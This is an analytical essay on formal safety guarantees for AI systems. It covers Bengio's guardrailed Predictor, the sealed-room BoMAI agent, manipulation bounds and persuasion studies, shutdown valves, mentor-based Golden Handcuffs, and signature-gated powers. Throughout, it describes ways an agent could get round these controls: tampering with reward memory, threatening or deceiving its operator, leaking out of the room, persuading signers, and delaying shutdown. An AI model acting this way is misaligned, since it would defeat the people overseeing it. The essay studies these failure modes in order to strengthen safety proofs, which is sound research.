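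The developers then train the Predictor, from a random initialization, to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities implied by the starting weights and a fixed set of data. The training score, or loss, measures only the distance from that posterior, so it doesn't depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. A guardrail built on the Predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm by more than a set factor.

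### What the safety bound says

The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. The proof sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band among randomly initialised networks, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share in any band. Then at every step of training

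P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is that the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of these two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly in practice. The theorem requires only that C be finite, which is a weak condition. If a band starts with a dangerous share of 1 in 1,000, that share can grow at most a thousandfold, because no share can exceed 1, so C = 1,000 is always large enough for that band. But that choice makes C × R at least 1, which is a vacuous bound.

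The case for small values rests on premises that have very different support:

| Premise | Support in the paper | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training never rewards consequences | A design requirement, plus a proof that the ideal posterior has a matching symmetry | Developers choose between trained versions by how users reacted |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | A geometric argument, plus a proof that assumes how errors spread | One flaw produces thousands of matching errors |
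| Harm needs many coordinated errors, or very large ones | A limit on which harms the argument covers | One slightly wrong answer about a drug dose kills a patient |
| Nobody curated the data to cause harm | An assumption, with informal reasons | An attacker corrupts the program that attributes claims to sources |
| The ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail | An assumption to check for each use | Many small, acceptable risks add up |

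The ban on rewarding consequences is meant to keep C small. If training does not distinguish Predictors by the outcomes they cause, it can favour dangerous ones only by accident. Bengio and colleagues express the ban as a symmetry, meaning that shuffling future outcomes should not affect training if the past and the starting probabilities stay the same.

In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the released forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to exert a mirror-image pull towards −5. It can still steer towards 0, because reflection does not change 0. They prove that the ideal posterior has the symmetry, but accept that it is difficult to test from the outside whether a real training process has it. A company could also break the rule without noticing, for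 instance by keeping whichever version drew fewer complaints.

To illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors could be, the paper describes a mental-health chatbot that would cause severe harm only if its guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. The figure is probably far too optimistic, because one network produces all the answers. If one Predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise slow emotional pressure as harmful, and that flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be at least 1 in 1,000.

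The paper's more detailed theorem has the same weakness. Under it, dangerous Predictors are exponentially rare if errors are spread over a huge number of possible questions, but the paper notes that this advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Confirming the claim is much harder, partly because random networks almost never reach losses as low as those of trained networks.

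The last premise in the table matters even if training succeeds perfectly. Suppose each release raises the odds of harm by just under 1%, which the guardrail allows. If the increases compound, 1,000 releases multiply the odds by about 21,000 and raise the chance of harm from one in a million to roughly 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but leave the details to future work.

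Those who doubt that R and C are small can use a simpler result from the paper's appendix. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and using it with the guardrail is then as safe as using the posterior with the guardrail. This result does not rely on the claim about rarity, but it still assumes that training converges and that the guardrail is adequate. It also gives no protection at any particular finite stage of training.

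### The authors' answers to objections

One objection is that a system rewarded for accuracy will learn to make the world more predictable. The reply is that the data are fixed before training, so changing the world cannot improve the score. Developers may add observed effects of the system's predictions to the data only for a new training run. This reply is convincing for a single run, but over several runs past predictions will have shaped some of the new data, and the theorem covers only one Predictor trained on one dataset.

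A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, as when a published price prediction moves the market. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor estimate what would happen if it released each possible answer. A separate program then chooses an answer that remains accurate after its release. If several answers qualify, the program must choose by explicit rules that people can audit, so that the choice does not become a hidden goal.

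A harder objection is that the network may contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. To address this, a component called the Explainer proposes reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates whether each one is true. Bengio and colleagues admit that this solves only part of the problem, since some internal representations may have no verbal form. For the rest, they argue that a network would have to make many coordinated errors to cause harm by withholding such knowledge, and that such networks are therefore rare. The argument then depends even more on the unproved estimate of R.

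They also argue that a system without goals could compete with agents, because other software can do the searching and acting while the Predictor only judges the risks. The theorem does not cover the safety of such a combination or deliberate misuse by people.

### Safe as far as the data show

The cautious guardrail's bound concerns harm under the true theory, which is why it needs that theory among its hypotheses. The Predictor's bound measures harm by the ideal posterior instead. Its proof therefore works even if every theory under consideration is false, but the conclusion is weaker, because it covers only the harm that the data allow one to foresee. (The paper does assume realizability in its separate argument for accuracy, on the ground that its theories can include any computer program.)

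The same limit applies to bad data. If someone arranged the evidence so that a poison looked harmless, a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would recommend the poison and still count as safe. Evidence can also mislead without anyone intending it. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe alternative to toxic refrigerants, and it was not until 1974 that two other chemists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone. A Predictor that exactly matched the posterior given the evidence available in 1930 would probably have approved CFCs, and the theorem's definition would not have classed it as dangerous.

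## The sealed room: limits on how far the agent can influence people

A forecast or a piece of advice changes the world only if someone acts on it, so an agent that can only talk to one person can do harm only through that person. A safety proof for such an agent can show a limit on what the agent has an incentive to do or on what it can get the person to do. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes the first approach. It considers an agent and its operator in a sealed room and proves that, under certain premises, the agent eventually has no incentive to affect anything outside.

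### How the room removes the motive

The agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the operator might ask for new cancer treatments and score each proposal. No information leaves the room while its one door is shut. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

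BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. It can influence the outside world only after the operator leaves, when that reward is already final, so it would gain nothing by seizing a power grid, for example. Nayebi's theorem for many rounds also assumes an agent that gives very little weight to the future, but BoMAI can plan any number of steps ahead within an episode.

This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation, but the agent has to learn this. Suppose it considers two models of the world. In one, its reward is the number the operator types. In the other, its reward is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believes the second model has a reason to trick the operator into tampering with the memory later.

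Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory use. Each model can use only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, while predicting the events of an episode, but has no limit between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A model in which the outside world can't affect the current reward can wait until the episode ends to compute outside events, whereas a model in which tampering affects the reward has to compute them before it can predict the reward, which should take more memory.

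They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode on, the agent's chosen model is always benign) → 1

Given realizability, the chosen model eventually predicts almost perfectly. The proof also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model (the Space Requirements Assumption). If β is small, the models that need more memory start with far less total weight than the true model, so by the betting argument behind the cautious guardrail, they will probably never overtake it. The chosen model will then probably be an accurate one that uses no more memory than the true model, and any such model must be benign.

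The paper also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who demonstrates the task. This result matters because an agent that did nothing would also be unambitious.

### What the theorem needs

The operator can't tell from the theorem when the safe period begins. Cohen and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

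The penalty may also have to be extreme. Suppose a model's starting weight is β^ℓ times a factor for the length of its program, and that this factor is 1 in 10³⁰ for the true model, which is roughly right for a 100-bit program. The chance that a model that needs more memory ever outweighs the true one is then at most about β × 10³⁰, so 99% confidence requires a β of about 10⁻³². With that β, saving a single memory cell multiplies a wrong model's starting weight relative to the true one by 10³², and the agent may need a lot of experience to reject it.

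The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, across ten simulated environments, successful game-playing programs tended to use wider neural networks in larger environments. However, the networks for two environments of the same size had widths of 400 and 1,600, so width depends on more than size. They present the data only to show that the assumption is testable. The assumption could also fail in a way this comparison wouldn't reveal. Under its definition, a model is accurate if it predicts what happens when the agent behaves as usual. A model might therefore save memory by being wrong about actions the agent never takes, and use that memory to model the outside world crudely.

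The proof also relies on assumptions about the room. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of vacuum and two of concrete, and explosives destroy everything if air leaks into a vacuum. Cohen and colleagues assume, among other things, that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes. They consider and dismiss signals carried by neutrinos and gravitational waves. The hardest part is stopping vibrations in the solid support that holds up the box, for which they offer a strategy but no finished design.

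A leak would reverse the conclusion. If a message could get out and its effects could come back before the episode ended, outside events could change the current reward, and the same agent would then have a reason to influence them.

BoMAI would take far too much computation to run, because it has to compare models of the whole world. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, describes a related method that is practical, called myopic training. Developers train a model without using any outcome beyond a limited time horizon, so training never rewards it for a scheme that extends past that horizon. This removes one source of long-term plans, but BoMAI's theorem doesn't apply to models trained this way.

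### The person in the room

The theorem does not protect the operator. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. It could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues reply that an operator can defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. They think people can safely fix deception by trial and error. For example, the operator could ask in the next episode for the best argument against the previous answer.

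The reply about threats is reasonable, but the reply about deception holds only if people find the mistake before it does serious damage. An agent with no interest in the outside world could still recommend a faulty dam design because it looked good on the screen, and the dam would be just as likely to collapse as if the agent had wanted it to. A constraint on outside harm therefore also needs a manipulation bound.

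### Counting the bits

The simplest such bound limits the length of the message. A message of k bits is one of 2ᵏ possibilities. Suppose that a message picked at random would lead to harm with probability q. Then q is the average of 2ᵏ separate chances, so those chances add up to 2ᵏ × q, and no single one can exceed their sum. Hence

P(harm from a chosen message) ≤ 2ᵏ × q

This is true however clever the agent is. It holds even if the agent knows the operator's weaknesses and chooses its message to suit them, because in any situation the worst message is no more dangerous than all the messages added together. But the bound doubles with every bit:

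| What the agent can choose | Bits | Bound if q is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.0002% |
| One of 1,024 designs | 10 | About 0.1% |
| Which of 20 true facts to mention | 20 | About 105%, which is vacuous |
| Fifty words, at 5 bits a word | 250 | Vacuous |

Bits also add up over a conversation, so two 10-bit answers are as bad as one 20-bit answer. The count has to include everything the agent can vary. If it can choose among 1,024 recognisably different delays before it replies, its 10-bit answer carries 20 bits.

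The bound suits an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, if people restrict its answers to a short list and q is small. If answering "Is this drug safe?" by coin toss would lead to harm 30% of the time, the bound for a yes-or-no oracle is 60%. The bound is most useful where a random answer would almost never lead to harm, as when engineers have already checked all 1,024 designs and only want to know which is cheapest. By the 3/n rule, they would need about three million harmless trials to show that q is below one in a million.

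Requiring the agent to tell the truth, as Nayebi's truthfulness score is meant to do, rules out some messages but leaves many to choose from. Suppose a buyer asks about a supplier, and half of the 20 relevant facts are unfavourable. The agent can mention only the favourable ones, giving the buyer the wrong impression without saying anything false. There are more than a million ways to choose which of the 20 facts to mention, enough to make the bound vacuous.

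Quantilizers allow longer messages. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a range of actions that people trust, such as the advice human experts would write. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction f. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before, so

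P(harm) ≤ P(harm under the base distribution) / f

If one in a million pieces of expert advice is disastrous, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% gives disastrous advice at most one time in 10,000, however long each piece is. This is the same inequality as before, with 1/f in place of 2ᵏ.

Quantilizing moves the difficulty to finding a base distribution that can be trusted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and asks where such a distribution would come from. The factor by which quantilizing can raise the risk above that of the base distribution also multiplies over a conversation. Choosing each of ten replies separately from the top 1% allows a factor of up to 10²⁰, although choosing one complete plan for the conversation would keep it at 100. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects limits on the amount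 of optimisation because they would reduce performance too much.

### How persuasive current models are

Both bounds cover every possible message, so they are very pessimistic for ordinary conversation. Experiments can measure how much today's models persuade people. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start.

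Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then limited a model to the debaters' speed and message length, about 55 words a reply instead of 294. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had had extra coaching. The model therefore kept roughly 70% of its effect with replies about 80% shorter. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

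Models can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, report that short conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A limit on how far an agent can change the operator's beliefs therefore wouldn't limit what it can get the operator to do.

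Persuasion also doesn't seem to depend much on lying. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a Google model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. It still changed beliefs about public policy and finance more often than one-sided information cards did. On health, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that people already held. Despite the instruction, 8.8% of the model's replies on public policy contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt.

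Effects are much smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 Americans to versions of a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation (0.36). Four in ten people assigned to the covert version never saw the argument.

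### From averages to a worst case

None of these figures can serve as a manipulation bound. An average of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved 9.4 points, or that one person in ten moved 94 and the rest didn't move. If nobody moved away from the model's side, at most 19% of people can have moved 50 points or more, since 9.4/50 is about 0.19. But some people probably did move away, in which case the share could be higher.

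A safety constraint usually concerns a rare event, such as an operator handing over a password. Even if the 2025 study had looked for such an event and found none among its 76,977 participants, that would only put the rate below about 0.004%, and only for similar people and models. Results vary a good deal between groups, and Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. An agent trying to get something from its operator could also choose when to act and tailor its approach, while most of these experiments assigned people and topics at random.

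The result of Velez and colleagues is reassuring about elections but less so about operators. The covert assistant had so little effect partly because its subject rarely came up. An operator, by contrast, has to read what the agent proposes, so the agent always has a chance to persuade them. But even among people the assistant did try to persuade, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument.

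The bounds allow far more influence than the experiments have measured. In part of the 2025 study, a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. Over seven turns, picking the best of 12 could make a rare outcome up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely. The measured gain was 2.3 points for open models and less for the leading commercial ones. The true worst case lies somewhere in between, and no experiment of this kind can locate it. But experiments can refute a proposed bound, and they have already refuted the assumption that a ten-minute conversation can't move people by more than five points on average.

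Limiting the operator's powers is probably easier than limiting the agent's persuasiveness. If an operator can approve only ten refunds a day, of up to 50 euros each, even the most persuasive agent can't extract more than 500 euros a day through those approvals. The proof then needs a premise about permissions, which engineers can inspect, rather than one about psychology. This works only for jobs in which the operator doesn't need wide powers.

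### A warning in place of a bound

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) sketches a proof that assumes a weaker AI will reveal the danger before anyone builds one that can manipulate people, so the proof doesn't limit manipulation. The developers make being shut down the AI's main goal and useful work its second goal. They put the AI inside two nested boxes, with a shutdown button between them. They make the outer box as strong as they can, but the inner one weak enough for an AI with nearly dangerous abilities to escape. To guard against manipulation, they might have the inner box open to anyone who solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

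Conitzer describes an AI by a list of its ability levels. For every dangerous list, the proof assumes that there is a lower one such that

- any AI at or above the lower list can escape from the inner box;
- developers will build and fully test an AI between the two lists before they try a more powerful one;
- that AI will immediately escape and press the button;
- people will then stop building stronger AI.

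It follows that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, since an earlier AI would have shut itself down and ended development. Conitzer presents this simple argument mainly to show how much one has to assume.

The inner box needs an exit for every dangerous ability, including ones that nobody has thought of. An AI that was very good at flattery but poor at puzzles would stay inside and could still manipulate its operator. The assumption of gradual progress is especially doubtful for persuasion. In the 2025 study, having a second model choose the replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A developer could therefore make a sudden jump in persuasiveness without building a more capable model. If out-persuading expert humans counts as a dangerous ability, it is already too late to install the valve.

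The AI's goals must also be the ones its developers intended. Conitzer points out that a language model told to shut down quickly might delay doing so to finish its other task, because it learned in training to complete every task it is given. A mistake here need not make matters worse, since developers can add the valve to other safety measures. The valve may also still catch some dangerous systems even if the full theorem fails.

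The last assumption is about people. A company gets no work out of an AI that keeps switching itself off, and the obvious remedy is to make the inner box a little stronger. Each time the company does this, the AI needs greater abilities to reach the button. Eventually, an AI that can manipulate its operators may no longer be able to get out of the inner box.

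## The Golden Handcuffs agent: operators who can be trusted

Designers who cannot limit an agent's influence on people might instead make it reluctant to do anything that trusted people have not already done. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe such an agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. When it loses confidence, it hands control to a mentor, which can be a human operator or an AI system that people trust. They prove that the agent will not be the first to take certain kinds of action. The proof does not limit what the mentors do, so its practical value depends on their honesty.

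### A large loss that never arrives

The agent learns from rewards that always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers have it believe that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number they choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. Suppose its routine earns 0.9 a step and L is 999. A new scheme could add at most 0.1 a step, so the agent rejects the scheme if it sees more than a one-in-10,000 chance of getting −999 from then on.

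At each step, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect, where value means a discounted average of future rewards. If that value is above −1, the agent follows its optimising policy and takes the action with the highest expected value. Otherwise, a mentor chooses the action.

Mentors also take over at random so the agent can learn from them. With the settings in the proof, the chance of a random takeover at step t is 1 divided by the cube root of t, and the mentor's turns slowly get longer. For an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99, mentors still have control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion.

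Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step (the capability theorem). They also prove that if L is large enough, the optimising policy never triggers a simple, decidable event before a mentor has (the safety result). An event is decidable if a program can always tell from the record of actions, observations and rewards whether it has happened.

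### Why the event must be simple

Take the event "the agent sends money to an account outside the approved list". The agent considers every theory of the world that a computer program can express. In one of them, the world works as it always has until the first such transfer, and every reward after that is −L. Before the first transfer, this theory makes the same predictions as the ordinary theory, so no evidence can distinguish the two.

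Let p be the probability that the agent would give to permanent loss just after a transfer. The most it could then expect is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1)p

which is −1 or lower if L + 1 is at least 2/p. With p at one in 1,000, an L of 1,999 is enough. The optimising policy has control only when some action has a value above −1, and it picks the action with the highest value, so it will not make the transfer.

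The probability p halves with each extra binary digit in the description of the event. The general condition is

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the programming language. An event that takes 100 digits to describe therefore needs an L of at least 10³⁰ or so, even if C is zero. "Serious harm to people" would presumably need far more. A one-megabyte program that recognised such harm would have about 8 million digits, and it would work only if the harm showed up in the agent's record.

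A larger L also requires more precedents. The optimising policy cannot cause an event for the nth time unless

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K + C)

If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must have caused the event at least 36 times before the optimising policy can do so.

Designers cannot simply choose an enormous L, because the agent treats harmless novelty the same way as harmful novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that the agent may be limited to what a mentor could achieve. The formula for precedents also applies to the event "the agent takes an action", which happens at every step. Ignoring constants, an L of 10³⁰ means mentors must choose every action for roughly the first 10²⁶ steps.

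The safety result does not assume realizability, because the theories that make the agent cautious are among its hypotheses whatever the true world is like. But it does assume that the agent weighs every possible program exactly, which no computer can do. Ebtekar and Cohen point to an adjustment that would make a version computable for events that a program can recognise quickly, though they say this version would still be very slow.

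The result also covers only events that the agent's own action completes. Suppose the agent opens a valve that it has often opened before, and the sensors then report the first explosion. Because the agent had taken this action before, the theorem guarantees only that a mentor takes over afterwards. By then the agent might also have built a successor without the handcuffs, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that a mentor may be powerless to stop it.

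### How long the agent has to run

The capability theorem takes the amount by which the agent's value falls short of its best mentor's at each step, squares it, and bounds the expected sum over T steps. No squared shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum is at most T in any case, and the bound is vacuous until it falls below T. At the run lengths that matter, its largest term is

4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w) × T^(2/3) / ε²

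where w is the starting weight of the true theory of the world and ε is the chance that a random turn goes to the best mentor. This term is below T only if T is more than

(4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w) / ε²)³

With a single mentor, ε is 1. If the true theory takes 100 binary digits to write down, ln(1/w) is about 69.

| L | Longest event description covered if C were zero | Steps before the bound can fall below T |
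|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 digits | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 1,024 | 10 digits | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,048,576 | 20 digits | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At one step per second, even the first row comes to about 700,000 years. With ten equally likely mentors instead of one, every figure would be a million times larger. The agent might catch up with its mentors much sooner, and a better proof might show that it does. For now, the theorem is useful mainly as evidence that this kind of caution does not stop an agent from eventually learning.

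### The worst mentor sets the limit

Ebtekar and Cohen state explicitly that the safety result rules out a catastrophe only if we trust that no mentor would ever cause it. This premise about operators is in one respect weaker than the one in the off-switch theorems, because a mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one, but it also requires the mentor to be honest.

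A corrupt mentor can do harm directly while in control, and the harm then counts as a precedent. If L is only just large enough, one transfer to an unlisted account ends the guarantee against such transfers. The optimising policy may then make them whenever they raise its reward, even if every later mentor is honest. The guarantee can still cover narrower events. After a mentor has sent 100 euros to an unlisted account, "the agent sends over a million euros to an unlisted account" is still new, but it takes longer to describe and so needs a larger L.

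An honest mentor can also set a bad precedent by mistake. Mentors inherit whatever situation the optimising policy has left behind, such as a fraudulent payment that needs only a final confirmation. If a mentor mistakes the payment for a routine one and confirms it, the mentor has completed the fraud. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study whether mentors can avoid this.

Adding mentors makes the problem worse because the safety result is limited by the worst mentor, even though the capability theorem compares the agent with the best one. If each of ten mentors independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 9.6%.

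### Trusting a terminal or a signature

Other designs concentrate the trust in one place. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent with an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new goal or order it to switch off. The design applies utility indifference to every change of goal so that the agent has no reason to interfere. For example, an agent that expects 100 points from its present goal and 60 from the new one receives 40 at the changeover to make up the difference.

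Holtman proves that the agent is then indifferent to "who or what controls" the terminal's future signals. The proof assumes that the terminal passes on its signals correctly, and that the signal inside the agent's computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A factory alarm that read the signal directly would break this isolation. Holtman also describes versions of the design that do not need the isolation assumption.

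In a simulated car factory, an ordinary agent with the goal of building petrol cars lobbied people to delay a switch to electric ones, but Holtman's agent never did. In a second simulation, where people would sabotage the factory if the terminal stopped working, Holtman's agent did lobby when its influence was neither very weak nor very strong. The theorem therefore does not rule out all manipulation.

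An indifferent agent has no reason to trick its owner, but it also has no reason to prefer its owner to an intruder who reaches the terminal. People therefore have to guard the terminal. Holtman's sample design puts the agent's computer in a separate building, with sensors monitoring a five-metre zone around it, but he concedes that absolute security against a determined attacker is impossible.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, rely on a digital signature instead. The operator writes down the agent's mandate, its forbidden effects and the upper limit of its powers, and a program computes a short fingerprint of that text. The agent can go on learning, but it cannot edit the text or the gate that checks its actions against it. Narrowing the agent's powers needs no signature, while widening them requires the operator's signature on that exact change. The signature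 also covers the old fingerprint, so nobody can reuse it for another agent. Their theorem is

P(the agent widens its own powers) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(fingerprint collision) + P(bypass of the gate)

where a collision means that two different texts share a fingerprint. With sound cryptography, the first two terms are tiny.

The bound has no term for a stolen key or a deceived signer. A thief who holds the key does not need to forge anything, and if the agent talks its operator into signing, the theorem counts the change as authorised. To bound the chance of any wrongful widening, one has to add

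P(a valid signature that the rightful operator did not freely and knowingly give)

Other researchers explicitly leave this term out. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) proposes controls on which options an agent may present to a human decision-maker at a bank. Its threat model excludes corruption or manipulation of that person and collusion among agents. That is a fair way to limit a paper's scope, but a bank that uses the system still has to deal with those risks.

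### How the premise fails in practice

Credentials are the easiest part to steal. In 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's credentials to order transfers of nearly a billion dollars from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank carried out five of the orders, worth about 100 million dollars. Its systems worked as designed, because the orders carried valid authentication.

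An employee who holds a signing key can sell its use without stealing anything, and someone under threat can produce a valid signature. Better authentication does not prevent either, because it establishes who signed but not why.

The hardest case is a rightful operator who wants to do harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could help a small group seize power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. A leader with enough obedient AI systems would no longer need those people, so a proof that an agent always obeys its operator would increase the danger.

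Designers can respond with constraints that bind the operator too, such as forbidding an effect regardless of who signs for it. But if that constraint contains a mistake, nobody can correct it. If someone other than the operator can change it, that person also has to be trustworthy.

### Can a customer trust the developer?

A legal dispute in the United States centers on a similar problem. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. In early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the challenges went to two courts.

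The government argued that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the supply-risk designation, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. At a hearing described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the three appeals judges suggested that unpredictable models and distrust of their supplier could justify the designation. The same two judges upheld it on 25 September 2026, and the third dissented.

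The other court had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into the deployed models, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. It argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

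The courts were deciding what the law allows, and neither estimated the chance of sabotage. Both sides have a point that matters for a safety proof. A developer without remote access cannot interfere with a model after delivery, but it could have trained harmful behavior into the model beforehand. Every developer has that kind of influence, so it is not by itself a reason to distrust one company more than another.

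The case also shows how hard it is to bind an operator. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's two restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Department used the model. A technical restriction would have bound the Department more reliably, but would also have given the developer the kind of control the government objected to.

### Requiring several approvals

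One way to depend less on any single person is to require k approvals out of n. Suppose each approver has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and corruption strikes independently. If a change needs three of five approvals, the chance that enough approvers are corrupt to force it through is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. This is a thousand times better than relying on one person.

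The improvement depends heavily on independence. If a tenth of each person's 1% risk came from a shared cause that corrupts everyone at once, such as a boss who can dismiss them all, the chance of a wrongful approval could not fall below 0.1%, however many approvals the rule required.

The three-of-five rule does even worse if an attacker always corrupts exactly three of the five people, chosen at random. Each person is then corrupted in 60% of attacks, so attacks can happen with probability 1.7% even though each person's own risk is only 1%. That makes the rule worse than a single approver, who would be corrupted 1% of the time.

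| Approvals required | Chance of wrongful approval if corruption is independent | If a tenth of each person's risk is shared | With the worst possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 1% |

Five separate mentors in the Golden Handcuffs design correspond to the "1 of 5" row, since any one of them can set a precedent. Designers could combine the five into a committee that acts only when three agree. A mentor in the theorem can be any rule for choosing actions, so the committee counts as one mentor and the proof needs no change. But the committee would have to make most of the agent's decisions for the first million steps, and it would need a safe default for when fewer than three members agree.

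Unanimity is the only rule in the table that is never worse than a single approver, but it gives each person a veto. If a developer and a customer must both sign, neither can widen the agent's powers alone, but either can block a change. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department, so he would presumably reject this arrangement. Vetoes are also dangerous in an emergency, so it makes sense to let one person stop the agent or narrow its powers, provided that stopping it is safe. Qin and colleagues already let one person narrow them.

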